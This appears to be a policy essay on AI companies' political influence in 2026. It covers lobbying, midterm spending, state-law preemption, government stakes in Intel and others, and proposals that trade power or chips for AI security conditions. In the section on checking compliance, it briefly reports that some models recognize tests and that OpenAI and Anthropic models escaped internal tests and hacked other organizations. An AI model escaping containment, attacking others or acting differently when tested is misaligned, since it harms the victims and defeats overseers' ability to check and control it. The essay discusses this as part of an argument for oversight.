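AI companies have used lobbying as well as structural power. On September 28, 2026, AI companies, investors and labor unions launched the American Infrastructure Alliance (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The lobbying group's founders include OpenAI and the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*).

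The alliance, which started in seven states including Indiana, Texas and Ohio, opposes local moratoriums. It proposes instead that large users pay their own electricity costs and make enforceable commitments on water use and community benefits. These are real concessions, and companies probably wouldn't offer them if they doubted that local governments would impose moratoriums.

The alliance's own survey in Indiana found that support for new data centers would rise from 19 to 44 percent if its standards applied. In Kokomo, the mayor adopted similar rules before an alliance member proposed the campus there. Indiana Public Media sees the alliance's influence in those rules, but the mayor published them in August, a month before the alliance launched, so he may have arrived at them on his own.

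Companies have to fight these battles state by state partly because the White House left data center laws out of its plan to override state AI laws. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* notes that a December 2025 executive order exempted them from the federal statute it proposed, although critics consider the exemption narrow. E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* reports that increased lobbying in Washington has helped hold off a national moratorium, though officials there have still acted on data centers.

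### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political groups with opposing aims, both funded by AI money, spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. The totals in the table are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the names of the funders are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
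|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the first $80 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its win rate is less impressive than it looks. Its biggest success came in a June primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. After that victory, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

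The industry's spending was less effective in the general election. A related group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers.

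Democrats won across the country, so it's hard to say how many races AI decided. But two thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians who see that result will worry about voters' views as well as donations. Donations may still buy access, and donors who only want to stop a bill have an easier job because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need to win over only 41 senators.

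### Attempts to override state AI laws

The industry wants one national standard instead of fifty sets of state rules, and the White House has tried to deliver it. Congress has been the main obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding.

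Pressure on individual states has achieved more. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor then unseated a state senator with almost 70 percent of the vote.

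Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because the governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and they had continued since.

The new Congress is unlikely to give the industry what it wants. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the leading House bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own. Companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states such as California.

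### What the government got from Intel

The US government has also become a part owner of companies in the AI supply chain. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since January 2025, worth around $30 billion, for shares or rights to buy them. Fourteen are in the chip industry. The Cato Institute's lower count of 30, reported in The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), excludes deals by a development agency that Congress had already allowed to buy shares.

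The largest deal is with Intel, a chipmaker that badly needed cash in 2025. The Biden administration had awarded Intel billions of dollars in grants, and the company had received $2.2 billion of that money. On August 7, Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Eleven days later a Commerce Department official told Intel that the government wanted stock in exchange for the rest of the grant money and warned against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation".

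The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) quotes board minutes in which he also said that a refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. Intel signed the deal on August 22. The minutes came out in a lawsuit by a shareholder who calls the deal extortion. Intel and the Commerce Department say the deal was legal.

The government's leverage over Intel came from the grants it was holding back. The shares it got afterward gave it much less control. It has no board seats and generally has to vote as Intel's board recommends, so it has less say than an ordinary shareholder of that size.

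The U.S. government gave up some control over what Intel built in exchange for a stake in the company. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* explains that the original grants depended on milestones such as finishing factories, and that the deal dropped these conditions for the money Intel received early.

One term does restrict Intel by letting the government buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. At the December 1 share price of $62.54, buying them all would cost the other shareholders roughly $10 billion, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep majority ownership.

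The stake also gives officials a reason to protect Intel. The Los Angeles Times values the stake at $27.1 billion, but that includes shares Intel will hand over only as it receives further payments. By late September the government had about 299 million shares, worth $18.7 billion at the December price. A decision that cut Intel's share price by 10 percent would cost the government about $1.9 billion on paper. There is little sign so far that this has changed policy. The share price fell 56 percent in the five months after its June peak, and it's unclear whether officials did anything to stop the fall.

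The Pentagon took a 15 percent stake in MP Materials, a rare earths producer, guaranteed a minimum price for some of its products, and promised to buy a new factory's output for ten years at double the market rate. If Chinese competitors cut their prices, the government pays, so it has a financial interest in keeping them out.

A government's control over a company depends more on the terms of the deal than on the size of its stake. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US administration obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions without owning a large part of the company.

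### The case against the deals and the case for them

Chen argues that calling the administration's AI policy deregulation misses how much the government is doing. It offers land and loans for data centers, finances exports of American AI systems and buys shares in suppliers. In his view this puts the risk of a bust on the public while a few technology and finance companies keep most of the gains, and it weakens communities that want to refuse a data center. He wants the government to use its ownership rather than withdraw, for example by taking board seats and setting conditions on labor and climate.

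The administration answers that AI is vital to national security and growth, and that other countries will depend on Chinese technology if they can't get American systems. Its AI Action Plan rejects "extraneous policy requirements" on public money, such as the child care conditions attached to earlier chip grants. Officials also point to the government's profit on its Intel stake.

That profit weakens Chen's claim that the public bears the risk without sharing the rewards, at least for the companies in which the government holds stock. It doesn't show that the policy worked, because a rising share price is no evidence that Intel built more factories than it would have under the old milestones. Chen calls the sums so far modest, and the 43 equity deals total about 4 percent of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone.

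Broader benefits may matter more than deals with individual companies. Chen cites an estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the Treasury $19 billion in 2025, more than twice the size of the Intel deal. The exemption favors anyone who buys a lot of servers, so it helps the largest companies without the government having to choose them.

### Two worries about the same few companies

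In a 2017 article, the economist Luigi Zingales described a loop in which companies use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. He called it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Suppose a company spends $100 million on politics and wins a rule that adds $1 billion to its profits. If it puts 10 percent of the gain back into politics, it can spend the same amount again. If it puts back 20 percent and the return stays the same, its political spending doubles each time. Voters or courts can break the loop by making the spending less effective.

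The opposite worry is that a few large companies are easier for a president to command. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth can check political power only if the two remain separate. A president can't easily pressure thousands of companies, but five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and each wants something from him. These companies also store other organizations' data and run services that people use for news and advice. A president who could command them could therefore make life difficult for critics outside the AI industry.

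In one small example, Trump called Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in April 2025 after learning that the company was considering showing customers how much tariffs added to prices, according to a CNN report that the AI Now Institute cites. Amazon did not go ahead.

Both worries can be justified at once, but when a company and the president disagree, Zingales's loop predicts that the government will give way, and the opposite view that the company will.

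| Case | What happened | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H200 sales to China | The government approved them after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive | Zingales's loop, though the government also took a share of revenue |
| Release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited it at the government's request | Command by the president |
| Anthropic's military restrictions | Anthropic refused to drop them and sued | Neither, since both sides held out |
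| Midterm elections | Well-funded candidates lost and cities restricted data centers | Neither, since voters overruled the donors |
| Return of Nvidia's chief executive | The board reversed its decision after Trump intervened | Both |

The Nvidia case is the hardest to classify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. By its account, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, and the board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him by November 23.

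After Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO, Trump said it "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting his*. He appears to have directed the board's decision without having a vote on it. No public evidence shows that he threatened Nvidia. He may not have needed to, since the company depends on the Commerce Department for export licenses.

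But officials told CBS News that Trump acted because he was worried about the economy (*Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*). If so, he was also responding to Nvidia's structural power. The directors had their own reason to agree, because Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent on the day Huang returned.

The US government's handling of Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, raises the possibility of regulatory capture. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Proving capture would require evidence that Nvidia's lawyers caused the handover and that it served Nvidia at the expense of enforcement.

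Congress may soon learn more, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia. The company has already started looking for Democratic lobbyists, since the president's support can no longer protect it from congressional subpoenas.

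## Using these levers to require safety and security

A government that can get a data center running a year earlier could, in return, require the owner to guard its models against theft, let outside experts test them, or stop a training run that looks dangerous. Three proposals describe such exchanges in detail, but only two of them include conditions on the safety or security of AI itself.

### What each proposal offers and demands

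In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 GW, about four times the size of Colossus 2 today. The government would put the zones where companies can build quickly, such as on federal land or at coal plants about to close. Companies would get faster environmental reviews, help with financing new power plants, and priority for scarce turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act.

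In return, they would have to protect the site against the most capable attackers, such as Chinese state hackers. IFP lists existing standards to meet, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. It concedes that these standards don't fully fit AI data centers, so it also wants federal agencies to help screen staff, track hardware shipments and test the defenses by attacking them. The proposal sets no penalty of its own but cites the CHIPS Act, which lets the Commerce Department take back money from chipmakers that break their security terms.

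The Carnegie proposal is looser. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would let governments move a project to the front of the grid queue if it met criteria that local policymakers would choose. They suggest clean energy, payment for grid upgrades, backup power, and a willingness to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. None of these criteria concerns how a company trains or tests its AI, although a government could add one that does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also name no inspector or penalty when they describe the scheme. Elsewhere, they support common rules for outside testing, and better access to chips for allies that share security standards.

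In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using chips as the reward. The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading AI companies would form a partnership to train frontier models. It would order the next generation of chips in advance and build a pilot cluster. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a set period. Licensed companies and agencies in member countries could buy the older chips. A company could still legally train a frontier model alone, but it would have to use chips the partnership had finished with.

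The partnership would assess the risks of each training run in advance, test the model during training, and protect it against foreign spies. US security agencies would guard the clusters, and an international agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate could monitor the licensees. Belfield mainly describes penalties for breaking the domestic rules he wants governments to adopt first. Regulators would halt a training run that broke those rules and could punish the developer and the data center. A company that refused oversight would lose the right to gather large numbers of advanced chips.

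| | Special Compute Zones | Carnegie's fast lane | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Land, permits, finance, equipment | Faster review and grid connection | First call on the newest chips |
| Demanded | Security against state hackers | Clean power, grid investment, local benefits | Risk assessments, testing, security against spies |
| Who checks | Federal agencies, partly by attacking the site | Each government decides | US security agencies, perhaps international inspectors |
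| On breach | Not set, with the CHIPS Act as a precedent | Not set | Halted training runs, sanctions, loss of chips |

### Do companies in a race spend too little on safety?

The case for exchanging power or chips for safer conduct rests on four premises:

1. Companies that are racing each other spend too little on safety and security.
2. What the government offers is worth more to a company than compliance would cost.
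3. Someone can check whether the company complies.
4. Officials will ask for the right things.

If all four are true, governments can make AI development safer through deals that companies have good reason to accept.

IFP supports the first premise by arguing that a developer that pays for strong security falls behind rivals that don't. Suppose two developers could each spend $500 million on security and gain $800 million from the lower risk of theft. The work would also slow a developer down, so if only one did it, $1 billion in business would move to the other. The table shows what a developer gains or loses.

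| | Rival improves security | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer improves security | +$300 million | −$700 million |
| Developer does not | +$1 billion | 0 |

The developer is $700 million better off doing nothing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore do nothing, although each would gain $300 million if both acted. A faster grid connection worth more than $700 million, open only to companies with good security, would make acting the better choice for both.

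Some evidence suggests that AI companies' security has lagged. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND study that defined five levels of security, and notes that no AI company then reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Companies may have improved since.

AI companies have accepted some limits voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The case for government requirements assumes only that companies will do too little on their own. If thieves used a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the victims would be outside the company, so even a developer with no rivals would probably spend less on security than the public would want.

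### Is the benefit worth the cost?

The figures support the second premise for very large sites. At the Carnegie rate, a year's delay would cost a 5 GW campus about $27 billion, and a three-month delay almost $9 billion. Developers want faster approvals. In a 2025 report, Anthropic asked the government for quicker permits and the option of building on federal land.

However, a company will compare the government's offer with its best alternative, which may be private land and its own turbines. The offer also has to shorten the slowest step of the project. In April 2026 a project near Richmond, Virginia, became the first data center project to enter FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits and publishes their schedules. Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026) reports the government's claim that projects in the program get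 a decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable ones.

An 18-month delay costs a 100 MW site $877 million in the Carnegie model, more than the $700 million in the example. But a faster federal decision is worth much less if the site then waits for a transformer. Construction in Virginia should begin by January 2028, 21 months after the project entered the fast-track process.

Some governments may not be able to offer data centers faster approvals, because voters dislike them. Pennsylvania has removed data centers from its Permit Fast Track program, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The Circular Data Center* (2026).

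The burden of complying depends on what officials demand. Incident reports and access for testers would cost little compared with the billions of dollars in revenue that would arrive sooner. Belfield expects the highest level of security, however, to involve intrusive vetting, windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices and perhaps the exclusion of foreign staff, which would make hiring harder and research slower. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with two of IFP's researchers and a former White House official, the host doubted that American labs could succeed without Chinese nationals. If vetting delayed a site by a year, it would cancel out the year that the government had offered to save.

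An offer of electricity can still be a stronger incentive than a fine. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which he unveiled in July 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) puts the minimum fine for refusing at $100,000 a day. OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day. At the Carnegie rates, a 1 GW campus without electricity would lose about $65 million in revenue a day, or 650 times the minimum fine.

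### Can anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can check a data center much more easily than a model. They can count chips, measure electricity use, look at access records and hire people to try to break in. Sastry and colleagues identified these strengths of compute, which make a security condition fairly practical.

Verifying that a model is safe is much harder. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Some models also recognize tests, so good behavior during a test is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers had early warnings about new models, or could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a danger threshold. If a permit had depended on staying below that threshold, an inspector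 could not have determined whether those companies were complying.

Conditions on a data center have an advantage over conditions on market access because they can apply before a model is released. Tim Fist, one of the IFP researchers, told ChinaTalk that he expected developers to use their most powerful models internally first. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organizations in the summer of 2026 escaped during internal tests, when no rule about public release would have applied. A site permit could require the owner to report such incidents and let inspectors see how it isolates a model during testing.

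Someone would have to carry out the inspections. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers because the government has not designated them as critical infrastructure. Commerce Department testers still rely on voluntary agreements. Warner's bill would tell the government more by giving the NSA a model's weights, but it would not give the government power to act on what it found. Developers could ignore the NSA's advice and release the model even if the tests were unfinished.

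For now, conditions are more likely to work if they require actions that an inspector can observe, such as passing a break-in test or reporting an escape within two days. A company could meet such conditions and still build a dangerous model, so the third premise holds for security and openness with inspectors but not yet for safety as a whole.

### Will officials ask for the right things?

The United States briefly tried the exchange through President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which offered federal sites to AI developers on certain conditions. According to the American Public Power Association, developers would have had to pay the full cost of their infrastructure, bring new clean power, strengthen lab security, and have the models they developed on those sites evaluated for safety and security risks. IFP thought the security terms were too weak and the clean power rule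 too strict, and asked the new administration for a better order.

President Trump revoked the order after six months. The White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements", National Law Review reports, but the revocation also removed the security and testing conditions. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists the replacement order's criteria for choosing projects, and none concerns the safety of the AI that the data center will run. Agencies could still write security terms into a lease.

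Washington now mainly asks companies for money. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes a policy of faster approvals for companies that pay for their own power and grid upgrades. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that passed the Senate in November 2026, would similarly make data centers pay for the transmission upgrades they need. Warner wants to test models, but his separate data center bill would tie a tax break to a green-building certificate.

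These requests are reasonable, since voters see their electricity bills every month but would not notice the theft of a model. However, they make the fourth premise the weakest of the four at present. Energy and land officials have the most valuable things to offer but no particular knowledge of AI, and when the Pentagon used its leverage over Anthropic, it wanted fewer restrictions on the company's models.

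### Conditions that disappear

Officials who want data centers quickly may drop their conditions to get them. The fate of Biden's order supports this objection, as do smaller cases. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Commerce Department adviser suggested that states ease reporting requirements for developers that invest in local communities. The adviser did not say which requirements he meant. If they included reports that inspectors rely on, a state would give up its ability to check developers' other promises in return for local investment such as job training.

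Enforcement also becomes harder after construction starts. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting companies lay pipes, wiring and cement pads before they have an air permit. Keri Powell, an environmental lawyer quoted in Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*, warned that these sunk costs would put heavy pressure on regulators to approve the permit. Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts instead that a company has to accept the host's terms once its building is finished. Both effects are real, because a finished site gives the company more to lose but makes a threat to close it less credible.

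Congress could make conditions harder to drop by putting them in a statute. It has full authority over federal land, as AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out. A later president could not revoke the statute by executive order, but could still enforce it weakly.

Governments can also grant the benefit in stages. For example, a 5 GW campus could get its power in ten steps of 500 MW, and the company would have to pass an inspection before each one. Withholding one step for a year would cost the company about $2.7 billion. This threat is easier to carry out because nothing already running has to be switched off, but it works only while the company still wants to expand.

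### Does building faster add to the danger?

More computing power lets developers train stronger models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. IFP eventually wants tens to hundreds of gigawatts in its zones. If the main danger is that developers lose control of an advanced model, guarding data centers against thieves does little to reduce it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that they want to change where companies build, not to speed up the buildout as a whole. They argue that a close race pushes democracies to cut corners, while a clear lead gives them time for oversight. Belfield similarly expects that his partnership would be far enough ahead to have time to test its models properly.

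A fast lane can add to the world's computing power or just move it between countries, depending on what is in short supply. If chip factories are the limit, quicker connections in Indiana mostly attract chips that would otherwise have gone to another country. If electricity is the limit, they put idle chips to work and raise the world's total. The Carnegie study quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling power his company's biggest problem, which suggests that at least some of the computing power would be new.

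Also, a lead makes development safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. American developers already have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but they still race each other. A fast lane open to all of them would not end that race. Belfield's plan might end it by putting the largest training runs in one project, but he acknowledges that China could respond to being shut out with espionage, cyberattacks or worse.

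### Safety as a pretext

An official with the power to reward safe companies could abuse it by declaring a friend's company safe. ChinaTalk's host asked whether a president could use the Defense Production Act to give an ally first access to all gas turbines. Critics see the same kind of favoritism in secret orders that punish a single company.

Arnab Datta of IFP answered that Congress could add safeguards when it renewed the Act. Ben Della Rocca, who helped write Biden's order, put more emphasis on the courts. Developers care so much about speed that a lawsuit that would halt construction is a serious threat, which gives officials and companies a reason to follow the law closely.

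The Senate's permitting bill may soon weaken that check. It would stop judges from halting data center projects on public land even if the government had skipped the required environmental review, according to NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*. NRDC, an environmental group, opposes the bill, which in late November was awaiting a House vote.

IFP's proposal has a similar problem. To save time, it suggests classifying some environmental reviews, which would make them harder to challenge. Outsiders would have less evidence of whether a company got its permit because of its security or its connections in the White House. A government that wants both faster permits and public trust could keep technical details of the defenses secret while publishing which companies applied, which passed and how long each one waited.

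### One project instead of several

Belfield admits that his partnership would concentrate power by reducing frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". His main reply is that rising costs will leave only a few developers anyway. He adds that allies and companies could object or withdraw, and that secretly misusing models would be harder in a project with many partners than in a purely national one. He also wants oversight by Congress and the courts.

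The reply that costs will reduce the number of developers is weaker than it was in 2024, because several American developers, including the newcomer xAI, are still at the frontier. Even if costs did reduce the field to three, going from three to one would leave customers, staff and the government with no alternative. The government could no longer threaten to switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

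Withdrawal is also a limited check. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, and an ally that left could lose access to the newest chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have the most influence, because the project could not get those chips without them. But Taiwan also relies on American military support.

Rules inside the project might help. Drawing on expert interviews, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board approve firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and that oversight become closer as these systems speed up the work. The board would protect the public only if it could refuse the officials who run the project.

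### Open conditions or separate deals

A government can publish one condition for everyone or negotiate with each company. Under a published condition, any site might get a decision within 90 days if its owner passed a break-in test and agreed to report incidents. In the earlier example, both developers would improve their security, and neither would lose business to the other.

Negotiating with each developer separately can secure more spending on security than setting one condition for all of them. Suppose one developer would accept up to $2 billion in security costs in exchange for getting power sooner, and another would accept only $800 million. A common condition that both accept can cost each no more than $800 million, for a total of $1.6 billion. An official who negotiated well with each could get up to $2.8 billion.

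The extra money may buy little protection, though. If the two companies have similar models, a thief will steal from the one with weaker security, so the public gains most from raising the minimum level of security. Separate deals make more sense when only one company has a dangerous ability. But they let officials demand favors unrelated to security, and they give the first company to get a deal a head start over rivals willing to accept the same terms.

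Even a published condition can exclude most companies. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a cluster at $44 billion per gigawatt, so the smallest one allowed in a Special Compute Zone, at five gigawatts, would cost about $220 billion. Lowering the minimum size or allowing several tenants on one site would let smaller developers earn the same benefit.

A fixed condition can also become outdated as attackers and models improve. Warner's bill deals with this by having a board at the government's standards institute regularly review the tests that decide which models the bill covers. Leading AI companies have instead proposed an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. It could probably update its standards faster than Congress could, but unless outsiders had real power in it, the companies seeking the faster permits would set the conditions for getting them.
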